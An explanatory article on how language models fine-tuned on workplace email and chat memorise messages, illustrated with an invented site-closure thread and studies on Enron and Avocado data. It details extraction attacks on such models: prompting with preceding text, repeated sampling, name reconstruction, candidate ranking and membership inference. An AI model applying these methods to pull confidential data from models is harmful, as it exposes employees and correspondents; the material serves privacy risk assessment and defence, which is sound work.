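# Confidentiality risks of training AI models on workplace email and messages

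## What workplace messages contain and how models are trained on them

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train general models on web pages, books and code. Many organisations now train these models further on their own email, chat and documents to get an assistant that matches the firm's writing style and can handle its jargon. Some sell the same archives to outside AI developers. In both cases, the model can store pieces of individual messages and repeat them to outsiders or colleagues who never had permission to read them.

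### What an archive holds

Workplace email and chat contain whatever people typed to get their work done, including abandoned drafts, salary negotiations, complaints about managers, legal advice, early discussions of a merger, and passwords pasted into a chat because the proper route was slow. Hardly any of it is labeled, unlike the facts people choose to record in the named fields of payroll systems and customer databases. An administrator can lock the pay column in a payroll table, but that doesn't restrict access to a remark about a new recruit's salary in a thread about desk space.

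Companies that buy and sell workplace archives recognise that they can contain sensitive records. When Google bought the failed Spirit Airlines' corporate data for AI training, it agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents (Smalley, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, 2026).

An archive also contains information about people who wrote none of its messages. An employee may mention a child's illness to explain an absence, or two managers may compare candidates. Outsiders who write to employees have no more control over how the archive is used than the people it describes. After a US regulator put the email of the energy company Enron online, Techdirt's *Personal Emails To And From Enron Employees Online For Everyone To See* (2003) described a message in which an outsider confessed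 to a youthful crush on an employee.

### Who may read what

Confidentiality inside an organisation depends on who may read what, which file systems usually make explicit. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes the standard arrangement, in which each document has an access control list naming the people or groups who may open it. The address lines of an email and the membership of a chat channel serve roughly the same purpose. An *access boundary* is the line between the people in an organisation who may read a given message and those who may not.

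In an invented example, a firm of 1,000 staff plans to close its Fenbrook site, where 140 of them work. Eight people discuss the plan in a thread of twelve messages: the chief executive, the heads of finance, personnel, operations and communications, the company's lawyer and two assistants. The thread contains the closing date of 30 June, a severance budget, the lawyer's advice on when the firm must consult staff, and the password to a folder with the draft announcement. One message mentions that the Fenbrook site manager is on sick leave. The other 992 staff, including everyone at Fenbrook, do not have access to the thread.

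Confidentiality is different from secrecy towards outsiders. The firm could keep the whole thread from competitors and journalists and still fail at confidentiality if a Fenbrook technician learned the closing date from the company's own assistant. Confidentiality also differs from personal privacy. The sick leave is a personal detail, and the site manager has a privacy interest in it no matter who reads it, including the eight. The closing date identifies nobody, but it would do more damage than anything else in the thread if it got out early, and a safeguard that looks only for personal details would miss it.

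Bhatt and colleagues argue that companies need to protect much more than personal details, including strategic plans, internal policies and the communications of single departments. Their example is a model that is trained on pay policy only the personnel department may read, and then made available to an employee outside that department. If a firm trains one model on every department's text and gives everyone access to it, the restrictions between departments no longer work in practice, even though each document's access list is unchanged. The model also doesn't have to quote a document exactly to cause harm, since a paraphrase of the Fenbrook plan would be just as useful to the technician.

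### How training works

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, set out the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

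Here wᵢ is the i-th token and the upright bar means "given". Training goes through a body of text and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probability. To generate text, the software picks a likely next token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

The usual score for such a model is *perplexity*, which measures how badly it predicts a text, so lower is better. Researchers calculate it by averaging the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave the correct tokens, reversing the sign and raising 2 to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20.

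Suppose the Fenbrook thread is in the training text. When the context is "Fenbrook will close on 30" and the correct next token is "June", the training procedure shifts the weights to make "June" more likely there. It uses the same arithmetic to make "much" more likely after "Thank you very". Inan and colleagues conclude that any useful model will predict some of its training text correctly, so it will always reproduce some of that text. For confidentiality, it matters whether the reproduced text is a phrase that thousands of people use or one that a single person wrote.

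Few organisations train a model from scratch. Most start with a *base model*, a general model that a developer has already trained, and continue training it in the same way on a smaller, specific set of texts. This is called *fine-tuning*, and full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model.

A method that needs less computation leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only ones it trains. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many. The firm can store the adapter as a separate file and attach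 it only for certain users. The training text still shapes the adapter's weights, however, so even a small adapter may hold secrets.

In *retrieval*, a search system looks through the archive for passages that seem relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model bases its answer on those passages. It is not trained on the messages, so its weights don't change.

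Retrieval and fine-tuning handle access permissions differently. In retrieval, each message remains a separate item with its own list of permitted readers, which the search system can check before it passes anything on. If the system fails to check, the technician could still receive the Fenbrook thread, and more directly than through a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning blends all the messages into one set of numbers, with no record of which message contributed what or who was allowed to read it.

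Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds a firm's specialised knowledge more effectively than retrieval does. It also shortens the text the model must process with each question, which lowers running costs. They see retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning, not a replacement. Microsoft sells fine-tuning to companies, so it has a stake in that view, but the cost saving is real enough to explain why firms consider training on text they could search instead.

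### What organisations use the models for

Models trained on messages were first used to help people write email. Google's Smart Reply suggested short answers to incoming messages from a fairly small list curated by people, which was unlikely to include a private sentence. Its successor, Smart Compose, completed sentences as the user typed, so it had to generate text freely. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google trained it on about 8 billion English messages, with the subject line, the previous email, the date and the user's locale as context.

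Nobody on the project could look at the underlying messages. The software replaced personal names, email addresses, phone numbers and infrequent words with placeholders, and it removed greetings, sign-offs and quoted text. The team then tested whether the only phrases the model had memorised were ones that several users shared. The English model's design was also a safeguard. Its vocabulary was the 50,000 most frequent words, so it could not produce a rare name such as Fenbrook.

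To tailor suggestions to each user, Google trained a second, much simpler model on that person's own sent mail. The product blended the two models' probabilities, and a weight of 0.4 for the personal model worked best in offline tests. In a test account, the shared model alone completed the start of a word as "small group", while the blended models completed it as "smartcompose", the name of the project. The product thus suggested rare words only to someone who had already typed them.

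Current models lack the protection of a short word list because they build words from fragments and can spell out any name, password or account number. Inan and colleagues saw this effect when they fine-tuned a small model of this type on Reddit posts. Among the passages it reproduced, many of those that a model not trained on the posts rated least likely contained personal details. They concluded that fragment-based vocabularies make it much more important to clean the text before training.

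Today's workplace assistants finish sentences, draft documents, answer staff questions and carry out multi-step tasks. Suppliers also offer to tune them on a customer's own material. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), for example, uses call transcripts, knowledge bases and office files. Most people who query such a model are colleagues of those who wrote the text, so they know the names of the sites and managers and which questions to ask.

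Start-ups going out of business also sell their email and Slack messages, for as much as hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Gizmodo report citing Forbes. Developers want these messages to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise office tasks. After such a sale, the company that set the access restrictions may no longer exist to enforce them.

### The Enron and Avocado collections

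Companies do not publish their email, so research on these risks relies heavily on two collections that reached researchers in unusual ways.

The better-known collection comes from Enron. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, released the messages on 26 March 2003 during its investigation of the company, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*. The Library of Congress's *Enron email dataset* entry describes a version with about half a million messages from roughly 150 users, mostly senior management, without attachments. EnronData's *Enron Email Datasets* compares versions ranging from 200,399 to over a million records.

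Cleaning explains part of the spread. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, started with 619,446 messages from 158 users and removed software-generated folders, many of them full of duplicates, which left the 200,399. Training on the raw version therefore repeats many messages, which makes a model more likely to store them. About 62 per cent of the cleaned messages belong to threads. Half of the threads have only two messages, and about one in eighteen has more than ten, so an exchange as long as the Fenbrook one is uncommon but not extraordinary.

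Avocado is a corporate collection with much tighter controls. According to NYU's *Avocado Research Email Collection*, it came from Microsoft Outlook files for 282 accounts, three of which yielded nothing. The files held calendar entries and contacts as well as mail, and some accounts did not belong to people. NYU's researchers must submit a data management plan and accept the terms of use before they see any of it. In *Privacy Regularization*, Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 60,000 samples from 100 Avocado users. They describe strict licence terms, including a requirement to obtain any approval the researcher's institution requires for work with human subjects, but note that the licence does not specify what consent the correspondents gave. They also removed names before training, which is sensible but makes the data less like what a company would actually use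 to train a model.

These collections only partly stand in for a modern archive. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) calls Enron a realistic proxy because workplace assistants operate over similar stores of email, chat and documents. That is fair for the form of the material, since people still forward, quote, gossip and leave important points deep in a message. Enron is a much weaker guide to how much would leak from a particular company today, because the messages are more than twenty years old and neither collection contains the workplace chat in which so much business now takes place. Enron is also much smaller than the Spirit archive, which holds an estimated 100 million emails, over 160 times Enron's raw count. The SmarterArticles blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a court filing that puts the Spirit figure at about 1.9 billion.

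Experiments that fine-tune a model on the Enron email can mislead, because the base model may already have been trained on it. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, note that the Pile, a large public training set used for GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, includes the Enron email. With the right prompt, the largest of these models gave the correct email address for about 3 per cent of the people tested, without any fine-tuning. If someone had fine-tuned that model on Enron before the test, those answers would have looked like leaks from the fine-tuning. Avocado's licence probably keeps it out of most public training sets, which is one reason to use it despite the paperwork.

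Researchers can account for overlap with earlier training text by asking the base model the same questions before fine-tuning it, or by planting invented facts that the earlier text could not have contained. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) still takes its pairs of people and email addresses from Enron, but it includes control tests with unseen identities and with random pairings.

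## How a model stores individual messages, and how storage is measured

### From the training loss to a stored string

Training has no separate step that selects what a model should remember, so a secret such as the Fenbrook closing date enters the weights the same way as ordinary office English.

For each token in the training text, the software calculates a *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model already gives "much" a probability of 95 per cent after "Thank you very", the loss is about 0.07 in base-2 logarithms. Before training on the Fenbrook thread, the model has no information about the closing date, so it might give the correct token after "Fenbrook will close on" a probability of 1 in 500, for a loss of about 9.

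The software then works out the *gradient*, meaning how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It averages the gradients over a small batch of examples and moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, an early study of memorisation in language models, give the rule as

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (1/m) × Σ ∇L

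Here θ is the model's weights, m is the number of examples in the batch, ∇L is the gradient on one example, and η is the *learning rate*, which sets the step size. In a standard language model, the upward push on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so the push is about 20 times as strong for the date as for "much".

Thousands of messages contain "Thank you very much", so a model can learn to predict the phrase without any particular one of them. If a message gives a closing date, hardly anything else in the archive helps to predict that date. The loss on that token can therefore fall only if the weights come to link the date with the particular words around it. The model has stored the message when it has formed this link, which is spread across many weights and so can't be found in any one place.

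Memorisation also fades as training moves on to other text. Carlini and colleagues put an invented number near the start of a small collection of news text, so that it came up at the same point in every training pass. Signs of memorisation jumped immediately after each batch that contained the number, then declined until the next pass.

### Why a model that generalises well still memorises

Developers guard against training a model for too long by testing it on text they have held back and stopping when its performance there begins to worsen. Carlini and colleagues found that this precaution doesn't prevent memorisation. They added one sentence containing a US social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 weights, too few to hold the whole text. They stopped when the model did best on the held-back text, and it still completed the number when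 given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits. In a related run on a twentieth of the news text, memorisation was strongest when performance on the held-back text was best.

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman offered a theoretical explanation for memorisation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Informally, a training procedure memorises an example's label if the resulting model predicts that label but a model trained on the same data without the example probably would not. Feldman argued that a procedure may have to memorise in this sense to approach the best possible accuracy on new cases, because real data have a long tail of rare and atypical instances.

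The tail matters because many rare topics can add up to a sizeable share of a firm's mail. Suppose the mail includes 1,000 unusual topics, each of which comes up in one message in 10,000, so that together they account for 10 per cent of it. In an archive of 10,000 messages, each topic appears once on average, and about 37 per cent of them appear exactly once. A model that learned nothing from examples that appeared only once would have no training on those topics, which make up nearly 4 per cent of future messages.

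The training procedure cannot distinguish which of these single examples will be useful. A supplier's odd invoice code may come up again next month, but the Fenbrook closing date is no use for writing other emails. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), useless and mislabelled examples look just like the rare examples that improve later predictions during training, so the model is likely to memorise both. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

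However, Feldman's result concerns labels in classification problems, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. The theory gives a good reason to expect some memorisation in any useful model. It doesn't show that a writing assistant has to memorise exact phone numbers, and the social security number in the news experiment did not improve predictions of financial news.

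### Small archives and repeated passes

Fine-tuning on one organisation's mail makes a model more likely to store individual messages. Each message is a much larger share of the training text, and training usually goes through that text several times. A message in the cleaned Enron corpus has about 40,000 times as large a share as one in the collection that Google used for Smart Compose. In a small archive, each message is also repeated much sooner, so training on other text has less time to weaken what the model stored.

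The number of passes varies widely, and three is modest for an adapter. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, made between 10 and 25 passes, depending on the dataset, and stopped when performance on the task no longer improved. They chose their settings for performance alone, as a company with no privacy specialist on the project might well do.

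### How email repeats itself

Most mail programs copy the earlier conversation into each reply, so a thread repeats its early messages many times. If every reply in the twelve-message Fenbrook thread quotes everything before it, the opening message occurs 12 times, the second 11 times and the last once, for a total of 78 passages. Each of the eight participants has a copy of the thread, so the opening message occurs 96 times if the firm exports all eight mailboxes. If the chief executive typed the closing date once in that message, three passes of training would process the date 288 times.

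This is close to the worst case. Most threads in the Enron collection are much shorter, and people often trim what they quote. But sensitive decisions tend to involve several senior people and many rounds of replies, so the most confidential threads may be among the most heavily duplicated.

Removing duplicates helps, and how much depends on what the software counts as a duplicate. The table shows the effect on the Fenbrook thread.

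| How the firm prepares the thread | Copies of the opening message | Copies of all twelve messages combined |
|---|---|---|
| One mailbox, unprocessed | 12 | 78 |
| Eight mailboxes, unprocessed | 96 | 624 |
| Eight mailboxes, identical emails removed | 12 | 78 |
| Eight mailboxes, identical emails and quoted text removed | 1 | 12 |

Software that compares whole emails removes the eightfold copying between mailboxes but not the quoted text, because each reply has something new at the top and so differs from the others. Removing quotations takes a further step, which fails when people paste in old text without marking it or write their answers between the quoted lines.

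Neither method catches a fact restated in different words. The head of finance may write that the severance money must be ready by the end of June, and an assistant may create a calendar entry for the closure. Both stay in the data because no passage in them matches the original.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, cite earlier work in which removing duplicates reduced memorisation. However, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, note that the Pile included the Enron emails without removing their many duplicates. Even perfect removal leaves one copy of each message, which can be enough for a model to memorise it.

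### The Enron repetition experiment

The clearest figures on repetition in email come from Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They mixed 2,000 Enron samples, each containing a phone number, into 14,500 other Enron emails. They included 1,000 of the samples once, and four groups of 250 two, three, four and five times respectively. They then used LoRA to train adapters for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B (roughly 1 billion weights) and Qwen-2.5-1.5B (roughly 1.5 billion).

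To test a model, the researchers gave it the part of the email before the phone number and had it continue with the most likely token at each step, which is called *greedy decoding*. They counted a success only if every digit was correct.

| Numbers recovered when the sample appeared | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
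| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The dip for Llama between three and four copies is seven phone numbers out of 250, so it is probably due to chance. Training made three passes over the data, so the software processed a sample three times if it appeared once and 15 times if it appeared five times. Even 15 is far fewer than the 288 in the Fenbrook example.

The test made recovery fairly easy because it supplied the preceding text word for word, which someone outside a confidential thread would not normally have. Phone numbers are a partial exception, since they often follow a name and job title in a signature, and any colleague could type those.

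Al Sahili and colleagues do not report how the two models did on the same prompts before fine-tuning. Either model may already have been trained on the Enron emails, and numbers at one company tend to share their first digits, so the adapter may have contributed little to some of the successes. A number from a sample that appeared once may also occur elsewhere in the background emails if the same person wrote several of them. The absolute rates are therefore less certain than they appear in the table. These problems are less likely to explain the rise from one copy to five, because earlier training should have raised the rates of all five groups about equally unless the groups differed from the start.

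### Task, model size and training settings

The task a model is fine-tuned for also affects how much it memorises. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), found high memorisation for dialogue and summarisation and low memorisation for sentiment classification. The difference persisted whichever method they used to pick the next token. This suggests that a model trained to write emails carries more risk than one trained to sort them, though the evidence is mixed, as the work on details that appear only in the input shows.

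Larger models usually memorise more. Al Sahili and colleagues tested general models on 1,000 passages that each appeared once in the Pile, giving each model 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50 exactly. GPT-Neo with 125 million weights did so for about 20 per cent of the passages, and GPT-J with 6 billion did so for about 71 per cent. The benchmark's makers chose passages that were fairly easy to extract, so the increase with size is more informative than the rates.

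However, fine-tuning doesn't always add more leakage to a larger model. Szep and colleagues found that bigger base models revealed more personal details before any fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning models of 8 to 12 billion weights did not consistently increase how many they revealed. A firm that tests only the fine-tuned model can't tell which part of the leakage came from its own archive.

Training settings can affect how much a model memorises without visibly changing its quality. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings, and nine occurrences of an invented phrase were enough to make it extractable from one of them. Keeping an adapter small gives only limited protection. When Szep and colleagues increased the inner dimension of their LoRA matrices from 8 to 64, the total number of names they recovered stayed at 40, while the number of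 different names rose from 17 to 23.

### Canaries and exposure

Testing for memorisation is difficult in a real archive because nobody has a full list of its secrets. Carlini and colleagues proposed planting invented secrets, which they called *canaries*. The tester chooses a random secret from a known set, adds it to the training text a chosen number of times and trains the model as usual.

Suppose the firm adds the sentence "The server room code is 4831" to its archive. There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. After training, the tester calculates the probability that the model gives to the sentence with each of the 10,000 codes and sorts them from most to least likely. The position of 4831 in that list is its *rank*. Carlini and colleagues define *exposure* as

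exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

If the model ranks 4831 first, the exposure is log₂(10,000), or 13.29, the highest possible value. A rank of 100 gives 6.64. If the model retained nothing about the number from training, the rank is random and exposure is typically about 1. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed by someone working down the model's list.

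The same exposure can mean different things for different secrets. A closing date has only 365 possible values, so an exposure of 8.5 means the model ranks the correct date first. For a nine-digit number with the same exposure, nearly 3 million candidates would rank ahead of the correct one.

High exposure also doesn't guarantee that a secret will appear in the model's output during ordinary use. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the model ranked the planted nine-digit number first out of a billion. But the number began with 2, and the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, so greedy decoding would have started with the wrong digit. Someone who already knew enough of the opening digits could still have obtained the rest.

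Carlini and colleagues applied their methods to two email models of the time. They extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on the Enron emails. To test Google's Smart Compose, they inserted phrases of random words, each between 1 and 10,000 times, among more than a billion training sequences. The model showed no measurable memorization of the rarest phrases. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, which put the phrase in roughly the top thousandth of the candidates but far from first. The result was reassuring for Smart Compose, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning today, which involves a far smaller archive and a model that can generate any string.

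More recent work has shown that a canary's measured exposure depends on how often the other canaries appear. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite emails and planted four-digit codes in the answers as canaries. Codes that appeared twice had exposure well above the baseline when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but only baseline exposure when every code appeared twice. In a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when the others were equally rare, and reached the maximum of 13.29 when some of the others were more frequent. An email archive probably resembles the condition with mixed frequencies, because it contains both heavily quoted threads and messages that occur once.

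Exposure also depends on when the codes appear in training. For codes that appeared eight times in the email task, median exposure was 3.26 if they appeared early and 6.80 if they appeared late. The effect reversed in GPT-OSS-20B when the learning rate fell towards the end of training, as it does in many training runs: early codes then had a median exposure of 8.76 and late ones 1.32. If a company plants a few canaries and finds no sign of them, it has ruled out memorisation only for canaries planted in that way. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend varying the timing and mix of canaries before concluding that the risk is low.

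### Details that appear only in the input

Fine-tuning often uses pairs of texts. The *input* might be an incoming email and the *target* its category, such as "personnel" or "invoices". The software calculates the loss only on the target, so the model isn't trained to predict the names in the email. This doesn't guarantee that the names stay confidential, because the model has to process the email to predict its category, and the email's contents therefore influence how the weights change.

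Szep and colleagues tested how much of this material a model stores and compared ways to reduce the resulting leakage. They fine-tuned models on synthetic financial documents, German pathology reports and German hospital discharge summaries, using tasks whose targets contained no personal details. Then they gave each model the 50 tokens before a person's name and checked whether it produced the name. For the discharge summaries, the fine-tuned model generally gave the correct names higher probabilities than the base model did, which is evidence that it had retained some information about them from training.

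The models produced much less of it as text. With the financial documents, the success rate rose from 10.0 per cent in the base model to 11.3 per cent after fine-tuning. With the discharge summaries, the base model produced 25 correct names when the testers also supplied the first letter. Five fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random starting point produced between 29 and 91, with an average of 46. The number of distinct names hardly changed, at 15 before fine-tuning and 14 on average afterwards. Without the first letter, the models produced almost none. On the pathology reports, the smallest of the three collections, they produced no names under greedy decoding.

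These results support the claim that models store details from the input, but the effect was small and varied from run to run. They also complicate the findings of Zeng and colleagues, because the financial documents leaked the most names even though the task was classification. The base model could already guess many of those names, which partly explains the high count.

Szep and colleagues also found that how often a name occurred in the discharge summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often they extracted it. They suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Enron experiment, because the two studies counted different kinds of repetition. Al Sahili and colleagues repeated the same passage each time, so every copy strengthened the same link between a number and the words before it, whereas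 a doctor's name in a hospital archive appears in many different sentences. A message quoted repeatedly in a thread is more like the Enron case.

Schwarzschild and colleagues help explain when a model stores a detail in the target. They trained some models on inputs that contained a code the model had to repeat in its answer, and others on inputs with the code blacked out, so the model could produce it only from memory. They then tested every model with the code hidden. In a banking task, GPT-OSS-20B had a median exposure below 1.2 after 64 appearances of the code if the code had been visible in the input during training. If it had been hidden, exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

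The difference comes from the loss. A model that can copy a code from the input quickly learns to give it a probability near 1, and further training on the code then barely changes the weights. If the code is missing from the input, the loss stays high until the model has learned to link the code to its context.

Companies could design training examples so that a model stores fewer confidential details. Suppose one version of an assistant learns to polish rough drafts that already contain a closing date. It can learn to copy the date without storing it. Another version learns to write whole emails from a subject line, so it has to supply the date itself. Training on raw messages is closer to the second case, because the software scores the model on every token and usually nothing earlier in the message reveals the date.

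### The chance of extraction over many queries

Greedy decoding gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so a test that uses it shows only whether the model outputs each secret. Assistants usually pick the next token partly at random, so an unlikely reply may appear after enough attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities of a continuation's tokens to get the probability that the model produces it.

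If that probability is p and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a prompt has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the Fenbrook closing date on each attempt. The chance of seeing the date at least once passes 50 per cent at 693 attempts and 95 per cent at 2,995. If each of the 992 staff outside the thread sent the prompt once, the chance that at least one of them received the date would be 63 per cent, and a script could send the same number of prompts in an afternoon.

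The calculation applies only if people find the right prompt. It also doesn't cover whether they would recognise the correct date among the wrong ones, a problem that membership inference partly solves. Still, a firm can't declare a model safe after asking it for a secret ten times, because at 0.1 per cent per attempt, ten tries would miss the date 99 times out of 100.

Even a probability of 0.1 per cent indicates strong memorisation if the passage is long. To reach it for a 50-token passage, a model has to give the correct tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87 per cent. Cooper and colleagues use 0.1 per cent as their threshold for counting such a passage as extractable.

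### Near-verbatim extraction

Exact-match tests miss cases where the model changes a comma or corrects a typo. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token continuation as *near-verbatim* if at most five single-token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. The risk for a passage is then the total probability of all qualifying continuations.

Adding them up directly is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change just one or two tokens in a 50-token passage. Sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate for a passage at the 0.1 per cent threshold takes about 100,000 attempts.

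Their method searches only the continuations that the model is likely to produce. It starts from the 50 tokens that precede the memorised passage and considers the 40 most likely next tokens. It keeps the 20 most probable, extends each by its own 40 most likely next tokens, keeps the 20 most probable sequences, and repeats. At the fiftieth token, it has up to 800 complete continuations with known probabilities, and it adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original passage. The total can be too low, because the search may have discarded some qualifying continuations, but it can't be too high. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

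Cooper and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, using the Pythia models, whose general training text included the emails and which were not fine-tuned further. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, reproduced 3.84 per cent of the passages exactly under greedy decoding. Counting every passage with at least a 0.1 per cent chance of exact reproduction raised the figure to 6.52 per cent, and allowing near-verbatim matches raised it to 7.80 per cent. Standard tests thus missed about half the passages the model could reproduce with this much prompting. As a control, the researchers tried the method on 2,000 emails from a different collection and found no matches at any model size.

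Larger models again reproduced more of the passages. Under greedy decoding, the 1-billion-weight Pythia reproduced 0.74 per cent of them, about a fifth of the largest model's rate. The larger models were also more exact. For the typical extractable passage, the original wording accounted for about 5 per cent of the total probability of near-verbatim output in the smallest model and 62 per cent in the largest.

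These rates are far below the 33.5 per cent and more in the Enron repetition experiment, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens. Al Sahili and colleagues also trained their models on the emails in a small, separate run, whereas the Enron collection was a tiny part of Pythia's huge training set. The Pythia figures are more relevant to a company that sells its archive for general training, and the adapter figures to one that fine-tunes a model for its own staff.

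Near-verbatim matching measures similarity of wording, which is only loosely related to confidentiality. If the model changed only "30 June" to "30 July", the passage would still count as extracted, even though the confidential date was wrong. The test would also miss a paraphrase that reveals the secret, such as an answer that Fenbrook will shut at the end of June.

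## What deliberate questioning recovers from models trained on email

Most of the experiments so far gave the model the exact words that preceded a secret, but people trying to get confidential material from a company's model usually start with less. They may know nothing about the archive, or they may have a copy of a message with the names blacked out or a shortlist of possible answers. Their chances of success differ greatly between these cases.

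### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) designed a test for each of these starting points in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family, on part of the Enron email and tried to recover people's names. The four versions, with between 124 million and 1.6 billion weights, are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the methods.

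The *extraction* test assumes no knowledge of the messages. The researchers had each model generate text 15,000 times without a prompt, then ran name-finding software over the roughly 4 million tokens of output. *Recall* is the share of distinct names in the training email that appeared in the output. *Precision* is the share of names in the output that occurred in the training email. Suppose the Fenbrook firm's archive contains 2,000 different names and the model's output contains 300, of which 100 are in the archive. Recall is then 5 per cent and precision 33 per cent. A reader of the output couldn't tell from the list which 100 names came from the archive.

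In the *reconstruction* test, the questioner tries to restore one of the names removed from a message. For example, a technician might find a redacted printout of the message about the Fenbrook site manager's sick leave. The questioner has the model continue the text from just before the gap 64 times and collects the names it produces. The questioner then puts each name into the gap, calculates the perplexity of the whole passage and chooses the name that gives the lowest. This last step takes account of the words after the gap, which GPT-2 can't use while generating because it works from left to right. The score is the share of gaps filled with the correct name.

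The *inference* test also supplies a list of candidates that includes the right name. The technician might use the staff directory for this list. The method then skips the 64 continuations and only ranks the candidates.

As in other tests of fine-tuned models, the base model may already produce the right answer, or the message may reveal the name, for instance by mentioning the person's website. Lukas and colleagues therefore tested the base model too and excluded every name that it also got right. For extraction, they excluded all names that appeared in about 13 million tokens of the base model's own output. The remaining names are more likely to have come from the email, but these exclusions can also hide real leaks, because they remove the name of a private person who shares it with a film star.

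The table shows the results for Enron models trained without any safeguard. Scrubbing and differential privacy both reduced leakage sharply in the same experiments.

| Test on Enron names | GPT-2 Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 6.3% | 6.6% | 7.2% | – |
| Extraction, precision | 33.9% | 27.1% | 35.4% | – |
| Reconstruction from the text before the gap | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
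| Reconstruction from the text on both sides | 6.3% | 7.3% | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| Inference from 100 candidates | – | – | 50.5% | – |
| Inference from 500 candidates | – | – | 34.1% | – |

The words after the gap made a large difference, because an email usually names its recipient in the first line, with little text before the name. When the correct name was among the 64 continuations, the ranking step chose it about 70 per cent of the time, so the method failed mostly because the model never produced the right name. A list of candidate names removes that problem. Guessing at random would be right once in 100 attempts with the shorter list and once in 500 with the longer one.

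The models leaked names about twice as often when those names occurred twice as often in the training data, and they leaked some names that occurred only once. Models of different sizes leaked mostly different names, so a firm that tests one model learns little about whose names another version would leak. The type of text also mattered. For court judgments, the Large model picked the correct name from 100 candidates 70 per cent of the time, probably because judgments mention the same people repeatedly in similar sentences. Standard personnel notices and incident reports have much the same structure.

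The harm from a correct answer depends on the test. Many of the Enron names are first names only, and a list of first names reveals little about a company. Reconstruction and inference connect a name with private details from a message, such as an illness or a disciplinary case, so a 15 per cent success rate on those tests is more worrying than the 7 per cent for extraction.

### Membership inference

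*Membership inference* uses the model's predictions to judge whether a given text was in the training data. The answer alone can be sensitive. A journalist with an alleged memo about closing Fenbrook could use this method to check whether the memo was genuine.

Low perplexity isn't enough to show that a sentence was in a model's training data, because any competent model predicts "Thank you very much" well. Lukas and colleagues therefore trained *shadow models* on other samples of the same kind of text. If the target model predicts a sentence much better than the shadow models do, it was probably trained on that sentence.

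Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such a method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a text from the training data a higher score than a text from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. Lukas and colleagues reached 0.96 on GPT-2 Large after fine-tuning it on the court judgments.

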